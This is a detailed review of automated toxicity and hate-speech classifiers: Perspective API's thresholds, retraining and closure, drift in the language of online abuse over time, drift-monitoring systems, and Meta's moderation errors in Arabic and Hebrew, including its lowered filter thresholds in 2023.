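The simplest way to adapt Perspective to different people is to keep the score and let each person choose the threshold. Kumar and colleagues compared what each participant wanted to see with what a filter would have removed. The best single threshold matched participants' wishes 37% of the time, compared with 68% for personal thresholds. The team reports this relative gain as an 86% improvement.

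Personal thresholds removed many of the comments people disliked, but they were barely more accurate than having no filter. The team chose thresholds to maximise the F1 score, and the single threshold that did so had a precision of only 35% and an accuracy of 37%. These figures imply that it flagged nearly every comment, and that removing nothing would have been right about two-thirds of the time. The team also appears to have chosen each threshold and measured its accuracy on the same 20 comments, which makes the result look better than it would be on new ones.

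Thresholds for demographic groups helped much less. Setting them by age raised accuracy to 44% at best. Setting them by political attitude or LGBTQ status made no difference, and setting them by race lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

Changing the threshold makes a filter stricter or more lenient, but it doesn't change how comments are ranked. Suppose Perspective scores a comment with a reclaimed slur at 0.9 and a polite racist remark at 0.3. No threshold would let a reader see the first and hide the second. For 21.6% of participants, the best threshold was 0, which flags everything, so the score did little to separate the comments they wanted from those they didn't.

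### Whether groups could define abuse away

If each community sets its own standard, a community whose members enjoy abusing outsiders can declare that abuse normal. Those outsiders have no say because they aren't members. The Reddit data used by Kim and colleagues originally included r/Incels and r/The_Donald, neither of which still exists. A classifier trained on the removals in either forum would have learned to classify as acceptable whatever that forum's moderators tolerated.

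Such norms may also sustain themselves. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026) cites research on political subreddits with distinctive levels of toxicity, where new members' first comments were already about as toxic as was typical there. They may have been adapting to the group, or the group may have attracted people who already wrote that way.

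This objection applies less to personal thresholds, which only change what one reader sees. For the same reason, they don't help someone whose harasser is writing to other people.

One compromise is to set a minimum standard for the whole platform and let each community add its own rules. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) found that moderators of most subreddits remove personal attacks, misogyny, racism and homophobia, and suggested these shared norms as defaults for new communities. Earlier research on 100 subreddits, summarised in *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023), had distinguished such site-wide norms from norms shared by groups of subreddits, such as bans on meme replies, and norms specific to a single subreddit.

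This would answer much of the objection, but someone still has to decide whether a slur is an attack or a reclaimed word before applying the minimum standard. A classifier needs context to do that. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to take the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation as inputs. They acknowledge that this would mean storing more personal data about people who are already likely targets of abuse.

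### Silent retraining

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, which was reasonable because slurs and coded language change. But users could not keep an older version, and Jigsaw warned that it could not announce every update. The same text could therefore get different scores in 2020 and 2023. To a researcher who doesn't know about the update, this change in the classifier looks like a change in the texts or the models being evaluated.

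In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentence openings used to test whether a language model will continue them in a toxic way. The dataset's creators had labelled a prompt as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.5. After the rescoring, about 10,000 toxic prompts had become non-toxic and 232 non-toxic prompts had become toxic. The resulting paper, *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), reports a 49% fall in the number of toxic prompts, but its counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

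The changes also affected HELM, a public benchmark that had compared 37 language models by the share of their outputs that Perspective classified as toxic. HELM's operators scored each model when they added it and kept the result, so older and newer models had been scored by different versions of Perspective. After the team rescored the saved outputs, the figures changed for 13 models and the ranks changed for 24. One OpenAI model moved from 35th least toxic to 23rd.

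A small change, from 10.7% of outputs to 9.0%, caused that jump because many models had similar scores. The least toxic models stayed near the top. The rescoring therefore gives more reason to doubt small differences between models than large ones.

Papers on making language models less toxic had the same problem. The developers of one method, UDDIA, had compared it with older methods by reusing those methods' published scores. Their main measure was the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts. It fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts only months after the paper's acceptance. UDDIA also looked more toxic relative to the older methods than it had before. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs with the date of scoring, and that anyone comparing models rescore all the outputs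 together.

### One classifier as both filter and grader

Rescoring everything at once makes the scores comparable, but it doesn't reveal errors that every version shares. Those errors are hardest to see when developers use Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to grade the finished model. Google and DeepMind reported using it to filter training text, and benchmarks such as RealToxicityPrompts use it to grade outputs.

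Suppose a developer collects 1,000 texts, of which 100 are toxic. Perspective flags 70 of the toxic texts and 50 harmless ones that contain reclaimed words or African American English. The developer deletes all 120. Of the remaining 880 texts, 30 (3.4%) are toxic, all of a kind that Perspective misses, such as hateful insinuation without slurs.

If the trained model writes the same mix of text, and Perspective makes the same mistakes on it, the measured toxicity is zero, but the true figure is 3.4%. The test also fails to reveal that the model was not trained on the 50 harmless texts and may handle that kind of language badly. Human readers could catch the first error by labelling a sample of outputs. The developer would need to test the model on language that the filter had removed to catch the second.

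Some researchers used Perspective's scores as training labels for a new classifier or a less toxic language model, then used Perspective to evaluate the result. A system that copied Perspective's mistakes would score better than one that corrected them. Hartmann and colleagues base this argument on their review and on earlier studies of biased filtering, and they did not measure how much this repeated use amplifies errors. The argument holds whenever the tools used for training and evaluation share mistakes, but the size of the effect in real language models is unknown.

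Replacing Perspective with another classifier helps only if the new one makes different mistakes. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data released by Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

### The closure and what replaces Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes Perspective's closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone toxicity tool. Jigsaw stopped taking new access requests in February 2026 and is offering no direct help with moving to another service. After December 31, researchers outside the company will no longer be able to check earlier results by running Perspective again. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a fixed record, and have asked Jigsaw to release the models and annotation guidelines.

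Many researchers will turn to general language models, which can introduce new errors. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments from the Civil Comments data. Among comments that crowdworkers had judged harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it or a related word four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

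Using a model's labels in place of human ones can change a study's conclusion. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so the share of toxic comments in Haiku's labels rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while in the crowdworkers' labels it fell slightly. When Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person in a sample of the comments, about two-thirds of the false rise disappeared. They recommend having people label a sample of comments and using those labels to correct the model's estimate. In their tests, 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's result.

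Guard models, another possible replacement, can take a definition of harm in their instructions. Each community could then supply its own definition, but whoever writes the instructions would decide what counts as abuse.

Hartmann and colleagues caution against concluding that Perspective was worse than its competitors. Jigsaw published model descriptions, training data and its own tests for bias, which made Perspective's faults easier to document. In one of those tests, Dixon and colleagues found that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Closed systems have received far less scrutiny. To test the classifier that Instagram used to warn people about abusive comments, Kumar and colleagues had to post 200 comments by hand from an account with no followers. The classifier flagged 41 of the 150 comments that raters had found very toxic.

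## Hate speech detectors as language changes over time

Perspective's scores changed because Jigsaw kept retraining it. A classifier that nobody retrains faces covariate shift instead, because it stays the same while people change how they write. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, people coined "Kungflu" and other slurs against East Asians that were absent from the training data of classifiers trained in 2019.

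Old words also take on new meanings. "Gammon" once meant only ham but became a political insult, so a post such as "what a gammon" now needs a different label. This is concept shift, as is the reclaiming of a slur, which makes some previously hateful posts harmless. Events also create new targets. In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) describe a doctored video from 2020 that purported to show the journalist Ghada Oueiss in a jacuzzi. It set off a wave of hateful messages about the supposed incident, although jacuzzis are not usually associated with abuse.

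Computer scientists often call all these changes "concept drift". They distinguish "real" drift, where the right label changes, from "virtual" drift, where only the texts or the share of abuse changes.

### Why a random split misses the change

Suppose a scandal produces 100 abusive posts in the last month of a two-year dataset. If a developer sets aside a random fifth of the data for testing, about 80 of those posts go into the training set and 20 into the test set. The classifier learns the new names and hashtags from the 80 and recognises them in the 20. In a chronological split, the developer trains on the earlier posts and tests on the latest ones, so all 100 end up in the test set. Only the chronological test resembles actual use, because a deployed classifier judges posts written after its training data was collected.

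Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, measured how much newer training data helps a classifier, using 256,173 comments submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Moderators had rejected 16,850 of them. They trained one classifier on comments from roughly the first year and another on the same number of comments from the whole period. They then tested both on the same comments from the last eight months, none of which was in either training set. The classifier trained only on older comments had an F1 score of 0.590, and the other had 0.632.

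| Test month | F1, trained on the whole period | F1, trained on the first year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.693 | 0.655 | 0.038 |
| January 2020 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.010 |
| March 2020 | 0.642 | 0.525 | 0.117 |
| June 2020 | 0.572 | 0.473 | 0.099 |

The gap widened sharply when the pandemic reached Germany. "Corona" appeared 3,019 times in the comments from March and April 2020, alongside new words such as "Maskenpflicht" (compulsory masks). These classifiers used word frequencies, so one trained before the pandemic could not have learned what such words indicated.

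The gap between the two classifiers is better evidence than the decline over time, because the classifier trained on the whole period also lost 0.121 between November and June, two-thirds of the other's loss. Only about a third of its training comments came from the test period, which may explain some of its decline. The later comments may also have been harder to judge. The team balanced the dataset as a whole and not month by month, so the share of rejected comments may have changed too.

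In a second experiment, Justen and colleagues split the data into five four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each and tested it on the others. F1 fell by up to 0.31 when the test block came after the training block, but hardly at all when it came before. They attribute this difference to the way news accumulates, since comments from 2020 still mention the people and events of 2019, but comments from 2019 could not mention lockdowns.

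### When the date matters and when it doesn't

Jin and colleagues compared random and chronological splits on five datasets. They kept the share of abusive posts the same in every training and test set, which rules out prevalence shift. The table shows results for RoBERTa on the English datasets and versions of BERT on the others, with F1 averaged over the abusive and harmless classes.

| Dataset | Period covered | F1, random split | F1, chronological split |
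|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets (Waseem and Hovy) | 33 months | 0.833 | 0.663 |
| Italian tweets | 26 months | 0.749 | 0.651 |
| Spanish tweets | 10 months | 0.734 | 0.727 |
| Chinese posts about gender | 8 years | 0.775 | 0.768 |
| English tweets (Founta) | 10 days | 0.885 | 0.880 |

The drop in performance clearly depends on more than the length of the period, since scores fell by less than a hundredth of a point on Chinese posts spanning eight years. Those posts were collected by searching for general terms such as "feminism", which stayed relevant throughout. The Waseem and Hovy data, by contrast, came partly from searches for the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, and most of the abusive tweets in the chronological test set were about its contestants. Even a version of RoBERTa already trained on 11 hate speech datasets found only 40% of the abusive tweets in this test set,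 compared with 84% under the random split. It tended to miss insults that named a contestant unless they also contained a word such as "girls".

Time may not explain all of this large drop. Arango and colleagues found that two users wrote most of the hateful tweets in that dataset, so a split by date may also separate tweets by author. The two splits also have different test tweets, which may not be equally difficult. OpenAssistant, a general language model that received no training on this data, scored 0.072 higher on the chronological test set than on the random one, probably because more tweets in the chronological set contained swear words. If that set was also easier for RoBERTa, the true effect of outdated training data is larger than the drop in the table.

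Jin and colleagues tried to reduce the effect by deleting words tied to particular topics. The gap between scores on the random and chronological splits shrank from 0.129 to 0.097, which they count as an improvement in robustness. But the chronological score also fell, from 0.747 to 0.721, and the gap narrowed only because the random score fell further. A milder version of the word filter raised the chronological score by 0.003, which is too little to matter for moderation in practice.

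### Falling scores on Italian tweets

Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020), in *Time of Your Hate*, studied a service that monitors hate against immigrants on Italian Twitter. They trained AlBERTo, a version of BERT for Italian tweets, on about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017, and tested it on about 2,000 tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019. Its F1 score on hateful tweets fell from 0.557 to 0.330 over those six months. The score of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, fell from 0.540 to 0.256.

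Over the same months, the share of hateful tweets in the test sets fell from 32.5% to 8.6%, which alone can account for AlBERTo's decline. In September its precision was 60.0% and its recall 53.5%, which implies a false positive rate of about 17%. If recall and the false positive rate had stayed the same while the share of hateful tweets fell to 8.6%, precision would have been about 23% and F1 about 0.32, almost exactly the February score. Actual recall rose to 70.7% and the false positive rate to about 24%. AlBERTo was flagging a larger share of both hateful and harmless tweets, but these figures don't indicate that it had become worse at telling them apart.

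Florio and colleagues say the lower share of hate speech was a likely factor. They also suspect the labels became less consistent because the examples in the annotators' guidelines came from earlier years.

Comparing training sets on the same test month avoids the prevalence problem. On the February tweets, AlBERTo's F1, averaged over both classes, was 0.587 after training on the old tweets and 0.679 after training on a similar number from the previous five months. On the October tweets, training on 1,991 tweets from September gave a slightly higher F1 than training on all 11,000 old ones (0.679 against 0.674).

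Topics changed quickly. The team ranked words by how much more frequent they were in each month's tweets than in the old training data. In November and December the top words included references to the United Nations migration pact, and in January 2019 they were about the rescue ship Sea Watch, which the Italian government had refused to let into port. But some of the improvement from training on newer tweets may come from their being complete rather than recent. Twitter's interface had cut the old tweets off at 140 characters, so they averaged 24 words, compared with 38 in the test sets.

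### Twenty language models and six years of Reddit posts

General language models learn from far more text than these classifiers, and much of it is recent. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, including Perspective and several small classifiers, on 3,000 Reddit posts written between 2017 and 2022, taken from a dataset of online attacks in Singapore. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 posts to 0.60 for 2022 posts. Most other models also got worse on hateful posts and better on harmless ones. The paper attributes this to models relying on older associations between words and failing to recognise newer ones.

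GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, later than any of the posts, so outdated training is not an obvious cause. Prevalence is a likelier one. The paper does not list the share of hateful posts in each year, but its results make it possible to work it out. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, never called anything hateful. If p is the share of harmless posts, such a model has a precision of p and a recall of 1 on them, so its F1 on harmless posts is

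F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Its score rose from 0.671 in 2017 to 0.828 in 2022, which means that the share of harmless posts rose from about 50% to 71%, and the share of hateful posts fell to about 29%.

GPT-4o's two F1 scores then imply that it caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years. Its false positive rate rose from about 31% to 36%. If both rates had stayed at their 2017 levels, the change in prevalence would still have lowered its F1 to about 0.63, which accounts for four-fifths of the fall. The rest could be due to changing language or to harmless posts that were harder to judge in 2022. The steady recall makes it unlikely that GPT-4o was failing to recognise new forms of hate.

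The study's second experiment used 341 pairs of sentences that differed in one word. The second sentence in each pair replaced an older word with a recent one, such as "doomscrolling", so its label should have stayed the same. Six of the 20 models changed their answer on more than 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4o changed its answer on 9.4%. The experiment had no control that swapped in an ordinary synonym, so some of these changes may have nothing to do with the word being new. OpenAI's moderation classifier gave every sentence the same label, and its score implies that only about 6% of the sentences were hateful, or some 20 pairs. The experiment is therefore a poor measure of how often models miss hate that uses new words.

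### Whether static benchmarks pick the wrong models

Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that a high score on a fixed benchmark does not imply a high score on tests that account for time. They ranked the 20 models on four fixed benchmarks, including HateCheck and HateXplain, and compared each ranking with those from the two new experiments. Seven of the eight rank correlations are negative, from −0.07 to −0.31, and the eighth is 0.19. All eight 90% confidence intervals include zero, so the correlations do not establish that good benchmark scores predict bad results in the new experiments.

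The negative correlations also do not match the scores printed in the same paper. Ranking the models by those scores gives correlations of 0.66 to 0.75 between the four benchmarks and the Reddit test, and 0.57 to 0.68 for the sentence pairs. None of the 90% intervals around these values, calculated with the paper's formula, includes zero. The reported correlations between pairs of fixed benchmarks do not match the scores either. For HateCheck and Dynabench, the paper reports 0.39, but its scores give 0.93. The negative correlations are probably a calculation error, and models that did well on the fixed benchmarks generally did well on the new tests too.

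The agreement between the rankings is far from perfect, and some of it comes from weak models that fail every test. Three classifiers trained on deliberately difficult examples took the top three places on HateCheck but ranked ninth to eleventh on the Reddit posts. GPT-4o ranked first on the Reddit posts and fifth on HateCheck. A fixed benchmark can rule out bad models, but an operator choosing between good ones still needs to test them on recent posts.

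### Continued pretraining on recent text

The cheapest remedy is to train a language model such as BERT on recent posts, which needs no new labels. The developer hides random words in the posts and trains the model to guess them, so that it picks up new names and expressions. The developer then trains the model as a classifier on whatever labelled data exists.

Röttger (2023), in *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models*, tested this idea. He first tried posts from the social network Gab, but this failed because each month had only 1,941 labelled posts, of which about 9% were hateful. Röttger and a co-author therefore switched to a related task, predicting which of five political forums on Reddit a comment came from. For each of 36 months, they had a million unlabelled news comments and 25,000 labelled political ones.

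BERT became slightly better at guessing hidden words after continued pretraining on Reddit news comments from the same month, but matching the month did not help the classifier built on it. The classifier's F1 was 0.461 after pretraining on comments from the right month and 0.460 after pretraining on the same number of comments from all months. Without continued pretraining it was 0.454, so training on Reddit comments helped a little.

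The extra knowledge was mostly about news events. The model learned to expect "Kavanaugh" in October 2018, when the US Senate confirmed Brett Kavanaugh to the Supreme Court, but people in all five forums were writing about him, so the name did little to distinguish them. Röttger expects the method to work better for a new slur such as "Kungflu", which appears mostly in hateful posts. That is plausible but untested. A model can learn from guessing hidden words that a new word appears in the same places as older slurs, but not what moderators now consider hateful.

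### Labelling new posts and retraining

A hate speech detector needs newly labeled posts to keep up with changes in language. On a fixed schedule, the operator samples recent posts and has people label them under the current content rules. The operator uses part of the sample to test the existing classifier and adds the rest to the training data for the next version. Before switching to that version, the operator resets the threshold using recent posts.

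In the Reddit experiments, classifiers trained on labelled comments from the same month as the test scored 5.1% higher than one trained on an equal number from all 36 months. When tested on the following month, their advantage was 1.1%. The second figure is closer to what a platform could achieve, since it has to collect and label posts before it can learn from them. But that figure probably understates the benefit of fresh labels, because the comparison classifier had also trained on comments posted after the test month.

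The operator must also decide whether to keep the old data. Florio and colleagues trained AlBERTo on either the previous month's tweets or all tweets since September. For February, the F1 scores averaged over both classes were 0.673 and 0.679, so one month of tweets did nearly as well as five. Adding tweets from 2015 to 2017 lowered the scores to 0.636 and 0.667. The support vector machine sometimes gained from the older tweets, which fits its greater need for data.

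When hate is rare, annotators must label many posts to find a few hateful ones. At HateDay's average prevalence, a random sample of 2,000 tweets would contain about 14 hateful ones. Justen and colleagues suggest active learning, where people label the comments for which the classifier's predictions are least certain. This saves effort, but a classifier may label a post with an unfamiliar slur as harmless with high confidence, and annotators would then never see it. Even a small random sample has some chance of including such posts.

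### Monitoring for drift

Instead of retraining on a schedule, an operator can watch for signs of change and retrain when they appear. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, built a system that compares each new batch of comments with a reference batch. Some of its monitors need only the text and the classifier's scores:

- Text drift compares how often short sequences of letters appear in the two batches.
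- Toxic-risk drift is the change in the average toxicity score, or in the share of comments flagged.
- Uncertainty drift is the change in average entropy, which for a toxicity score p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Entropy is 1 when p is 0.5 and close to 0 when the classifier is nearly certain.

The other monitors need human judgments. One tracks the share of comments that annotators marked as attacks on an identity group, and another tracks the share that were toxic but missed by the classifier. If any monitor passes its threshold, the system updates the classifier.

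Xin and colleagues trained a classifier on earlier comments from Civil Comments, then monitored 6,500 comments from 2017. The monitors for identity attacks and missed toxic comments both triggered an update, after increases of 3.3 and 1.2 percentage points. None of the label-free monitors did. Text drift was 0.08, below the threshold of 0.30, and the average toxicity score had barely moved. They take this as evidence that monitoring the overall text is not enough. However, both monitors that triggered an update require labels, and an operator with fresh labels can measure the classifier's errors directly.

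Label-free monitors responded to a larger shift when a classifier trained on Jigsaw data was applied to DynaHate, a set of posts that people wrote to fool hate speech detectors. Average entropy rose by 0.22 and the average toxicity score by 0.14, both far above their thresholds. Text drift fell just short of its threshold. The team chose the thresholds by hand and reports no test on batches without drift, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

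After an alarm, DriftGuard retrains a small part of the classifier on 800 labelled examples. Most are toxic comments the classifier scored low or harmless ones it scored high, and the rest are ones it was unsure about. On DynaHate, this raised recall from 71% to 85%, compared with 82% for a random balanced sample of the same size. But the reported accuracy implies that the false positive rate also rose, from about 63% to 71%. The updated classifier had its threshold reset on recent posts to aim for 85% recall, while the old one kept its original threshold, so some of the gain in recall may come from the new threshold. Resetting the old classifier's threshold too would have shown how much. On Civil Comments, recall rose less, from 84.5% to 87.8%, but false positives did not increase.

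### Why concept shift escapes label-free monitors

A label-free monitor depends only on the text x, since the classifier's score is also computed from x. If P(y|x) changes but P(x) does not, the readings of every such monitor stay the same, apart from random variation between batches.

Suppose 100 of every 10,000 posts are hateful and a classifier catches 80 of them. Another 50 posts contain a word that most people consider harmless, and the classifier rates them as safe. Over a few years the word becomes a slur, but people keep using it in the same sentences, so those 50 posts now count as hateful. Recall falls from 80% to 53% (80 of 150), even though the text of the posts, the toxicity scores and the entropy are unchanged.

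A change in a word's meaning usually also changes the words around it. When "gammon" became an insult, it began to appear with words about politics instead of food, and a monitor could detect that shift. The monitor still could not determine whether the new posts were hateful. It might also raise an alarm during a football tournament, when people write about different things but the classifier may be working well.

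An operator can detect concept shift itself by having people relabel the same set of old posts every year under current norms and rules. Because the posts stay the same, a consistent change in the labels must come from the annotators or their standards. The operator would need to recruit annotators the same way each time, or a change in who is labelling could be mistaken for a change in what people find hateful.

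## Meta's Arabic and Hebrew classifiers, and other failures in deployment

Outside researchers cannot run the classifiers that Meta uses on Facebook and Instagram. The public knows about the classifiers' errors from a review Meta commissioned, rulings on individual posts, leaked documents and users' complaints. This evidence often shows that Meta removed the wrong posts, but seldom whether distribution shift was the reason.

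In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into a conflict in which Hamas fired rockets at Israel and Israel bombed Gaza. Civil society groups wrote to Meta about restrictions on Palestinians' posts and a rise in antisemitic posts. That September the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, recommended that an outside party examine whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias.

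### What BSR found

Meta gave the job to Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy. Its report, *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (BSR, 2022), drew on interviews with Meta staff and affected users, internal data, and a review of individual cases. The report found wrongful removals and missed violations in both languages, but Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user and missed more violations in Hebrew. BSR found no intentional bias, but concluded that some of Meta's policies and practices had affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently from others.

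The evidence for wrongful removals in Arabic is stronger than the evidence for missed violations in Hebrew. Reviewers can re-examine posts that Meta removed, but Meta had no measure of the violations it missed, so the Hebrew finding is based on internal documents and interviews. BSR published no error rates for either language because the data did not meet its standards for disclosure.

Wrongful removals per user are also a weaker measure of a classifier than its false positive rate. Suppose a classifier wrongly removes 1% of harmless posts in each of two languages. If speakers of one language write 20 harmless posts each and speakers of the other write 10, the first group will have twice as many wrongful removals per user, even though the false positive rate is the same. The comparison also ignored any difference in how often Arabic and Hebrew posts broke the rules, because nobody had that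 data.

### A missing classifier and an unfamiliar dialect

In May 2021, Meta had a hostile speech classifier for Arabic but no working one for Hebrew, which would by itself account for much of the pattern. Without a classifier, Meta could not use hostile speech scores to catch hostile Hebrew posts automatically, and it could not wrongly remove harmless ones that way either. Arabic speakers would therefore have had more wrongful removals of this kind than Hebrew speakers even if the Arabic classifier had been excellent. The Hebrew failure was a gap in coverage, not distribution shift. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the violence.

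Distribution shift may explain some of the errors in Arabic. BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate on the Palestinian dialect than on others, for two reasons. The dialect is less common, so the classifiers had probably seen fewer examples of it, which would be covariate shift. Human reviewers also labeled the training data, and some of them may have misunderstood the dialect, which would be label bias. Toxicity datasets have the same two problems with African American English. In both cases, more data would help only with the first problem.

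BSR listed the dialect problem as a possible cause for Meta to investigate. Meta could test it by having native speakers label random samples of posts in several dialects, then comparing the classifier's error rates across them. Meta's published updates contain no such comparison.

Other errors in May 2021 had causes outside the classifiers:

- A contractor's employee took terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade and added #AlAqsa to a block list. This hid the hashtag from search results, although people were using it for the Al-Aqsa Mosque.
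- A technical fault on May 5 and 6 stopped Instagram users around the world from resharing posts in their stories.
- Meta's content rules banned praise of Hamas, with no exception for its role as the government of Gaza. A classifier that applied this rule perfectly would still have removed more political posts by Palestinians than by Israelis.

Meta also introduced stricter rules for Jerusalem in April and extended them to all of Israel, the West Bank and Gaza on May 13. These rules restricted, for example, calls to bring weapons to an area. Such a change is concept shift for a classifier trained under the ordinary rules, because the correct label for some posts changes when the new rules take effect.

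The number of cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta had too few reviewers who knew Arabic or Hebrew. Each wrongful removal could also add a "strike" to the user's account, and accumulated strikes made the account's other posts harder to find. A classifier's mistake on one post could therefore affect many others that it had scored correctly.

### Meta's response

BSR made 21 recommendations. In its response, Meta (2022) committed to carrying out ten in full and four in part, said it would study another six, and rejected one. The table shows what happened to the recommendations most relevant to classifiers and their errors.

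| Recommendation | What Meta did |
|---|---|
| Build a working Hebrew classifier | Launched one by September 2022 |
| Add checks on changes to block lists | Required internal approval by September 2022 |
| Consider a classifier for specific Arabic dialects | Decided in 2023 to add software that recognises dialects |
| Send Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect | Launched a system in November 2024 |
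| Track how common attacks on each protected group are | Dropped the idea in 2025 |

In its final update, Meta (2025) counts 16 recommendations as fully implemented, one as in progress and four as needing no further action. These labels describe what Meta did, not whether errors fell. For example, Meta (2023) marked the Hebrew classifier complete in September. Two months later, Shtaya (2023), writing for the Middle East Institute, reported that Meta had not been using it on Instagram comments for lack of data. Meta's 2022 response had warned that classifiers for less widely spoken languages are harder to maintain because training them takes large amounts of text.

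Leaked documents suggest that Meta also measured its accuracy less systematically in Hebrew. The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024) reports that experts graded moderation decisions in Arabic, English, Spanish and Thai, but that the documents called this "unfeasible" for some Hebrew decisions. Meta replied that it had other ways to measure accuracy in Hebrew, including checks by Hebrew-speaking auditors. In October 2024, a joint letter published in ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024) called Meta's follow-up to the BSR report insufficient.

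Sending posts to reviewers who know the dialect could reduce both suspected problems in Arabic. Those reviewers should make fewer mistakes, and their decisions would give the next classifier better labels. Meta (2024) described the work as unfinished two years after the BSR report, although it had improved the routing of Arabic posts after the October 2023 attacks. The system launched that November is meant for the most serious types of content. Meta expects it to reduce errors but has published no error rates from before or after the launch.

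### The lower thresholds of October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram. Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell (2023) reported in the Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* that Meta made its automatic filters stricter, then tightened them again only for the Palestinian territories. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which retells the story, reports that Meta lowered the score at which its filter acted from 80% to 40% in several countries in the region, and then to 25% for Palestinians. A spokesperson said that more of the Palestinian comments broke the rules, so Meta needed a lower threshold to match its results elsewhere.

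The Oversight Board confirmed that Meta had lowered thresholds for other content too. The change covered classifiers for graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying, and applied to posts from Israel and Gaza in all languages. The stricter treatment of Palestinian comments appears to have been a separate measure. The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* cites leaked messages in which an engineer worried that this measure might be "introducing a new bias into the system against Palestinian users". Meta told the BBC that it had taken the measure in response to a "spike in hateful content" and had since reversed it, but did not say when.

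### What a lower threshold does to both kinds of error

Lowering a threshold catches more abusive comments but also hides more harmless ones. The example below uses invented figures for 10,000 comments, 500 of them abusive, and assumes that the classifier is well calibrated.

| Threshold | Abusive comments hidden | Abusive comments missed | Harmless comments hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 300 | 20 |
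| 40% | 350 | 150 | 170 |
| 25% | 400 | 100 | 270 |

The first change catches 150 more abusive comments and hides 150 more harmless ones. The second catches 50 more abusive comments and hides 100 more harmless ones. Each further cut tends to hide more harmless comments for every abusive one it catches, because the classifier rates the newly hidden comments as less likely to be abusive.

The choice of threshold implies a judgment about how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that a comment is abusive, M the cost of missing an abusive comment, and W the cost of wrongly hiding a harmless one. Hiding the comment is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)W, which means when

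p > W / (W + M)

A threshold of 80% is right if wrongly hiding a harmless comment is four times as bad as missing an abusive one, and 25% is right if missing an abusive comment is three times as bad as wrongly hiding a harmless one. A company might reasonably change its priorities this way when it fears that comments will lead to violence. But the formula justifies different thresholds for people in the same conflict only if the harm from each kind of error differs between groups or the scores are less accurate for one group.

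### Whether more abuse justifies a lower threshold

There is a statistical argument for a lower threshold. If abuse suddenly becomes more common, a classifier calibrated on earlier comments will give scores that are too low. This is prevalence shift, and Bayes' theorem provides the correction:

new odds = old odds × (odds of abuse now / odds of abuse before)

A score of 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, six times the odds of 2 to 3 for a score of 40%. If the overall odds of abuse had risen sixfold, for example because abusive comments had gone from 1% to 5.7% of the total, a score of 40% would represent a true probability of 80%. Lowering the threshold to 40% would then leave the standard of evidence unchanged. For a threshold of 25% to meet the same standard, the odds would have to rise twelvefold, which would mean abusive comments going from 1% to about 10.8% of the total.

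Ynetnews mentions a five- to tenfold increase in comments, but an increase in all comments does not change the share that are abusive. Meta has not published that share for either population, so outsiders cannot check whether the thresholds matched the change.

The spokesperson's explanation also fits a different problem. If the classifier is worse at recognising abuse in Palestinian Arabic, as BSR suspected, it will leave more abuse visible there at any ordinary threshold. Lowering the threshold would hide more of that abuse, but also more harmless comments. Suppose the scores of abusive and harmless comments follow two bell curves of equal width. If the centres are two standard deviations apart, a threshold that hides 80% of the abusive comments also hides 12% of the harmless ones. If the centres are one standard deviation apart, hiding 80% of the abusive comments also hides 44% of the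 harmless ones.

If Palestinian comments really were more abusive and the classifier worked equally well on them, a lower threshold could be a reasonable correction. If the classifier worked poorly on the dialect, Palestinian users lost harmless comments because of its errors. Both may have been true, and labelled samples from each population would show how much each contributed.

### When the same system decides the appeal

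The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision concerned a video posted on Instagram in November 2023. It showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza, and the caption condemned the attack. Meta's automated system removed the video under its rules on graphic violence, then rejected the user's appeal because of the classifier's high confidence. No person reviewed either decision. Meta restored the video with a warning screen after the Board took up the case.

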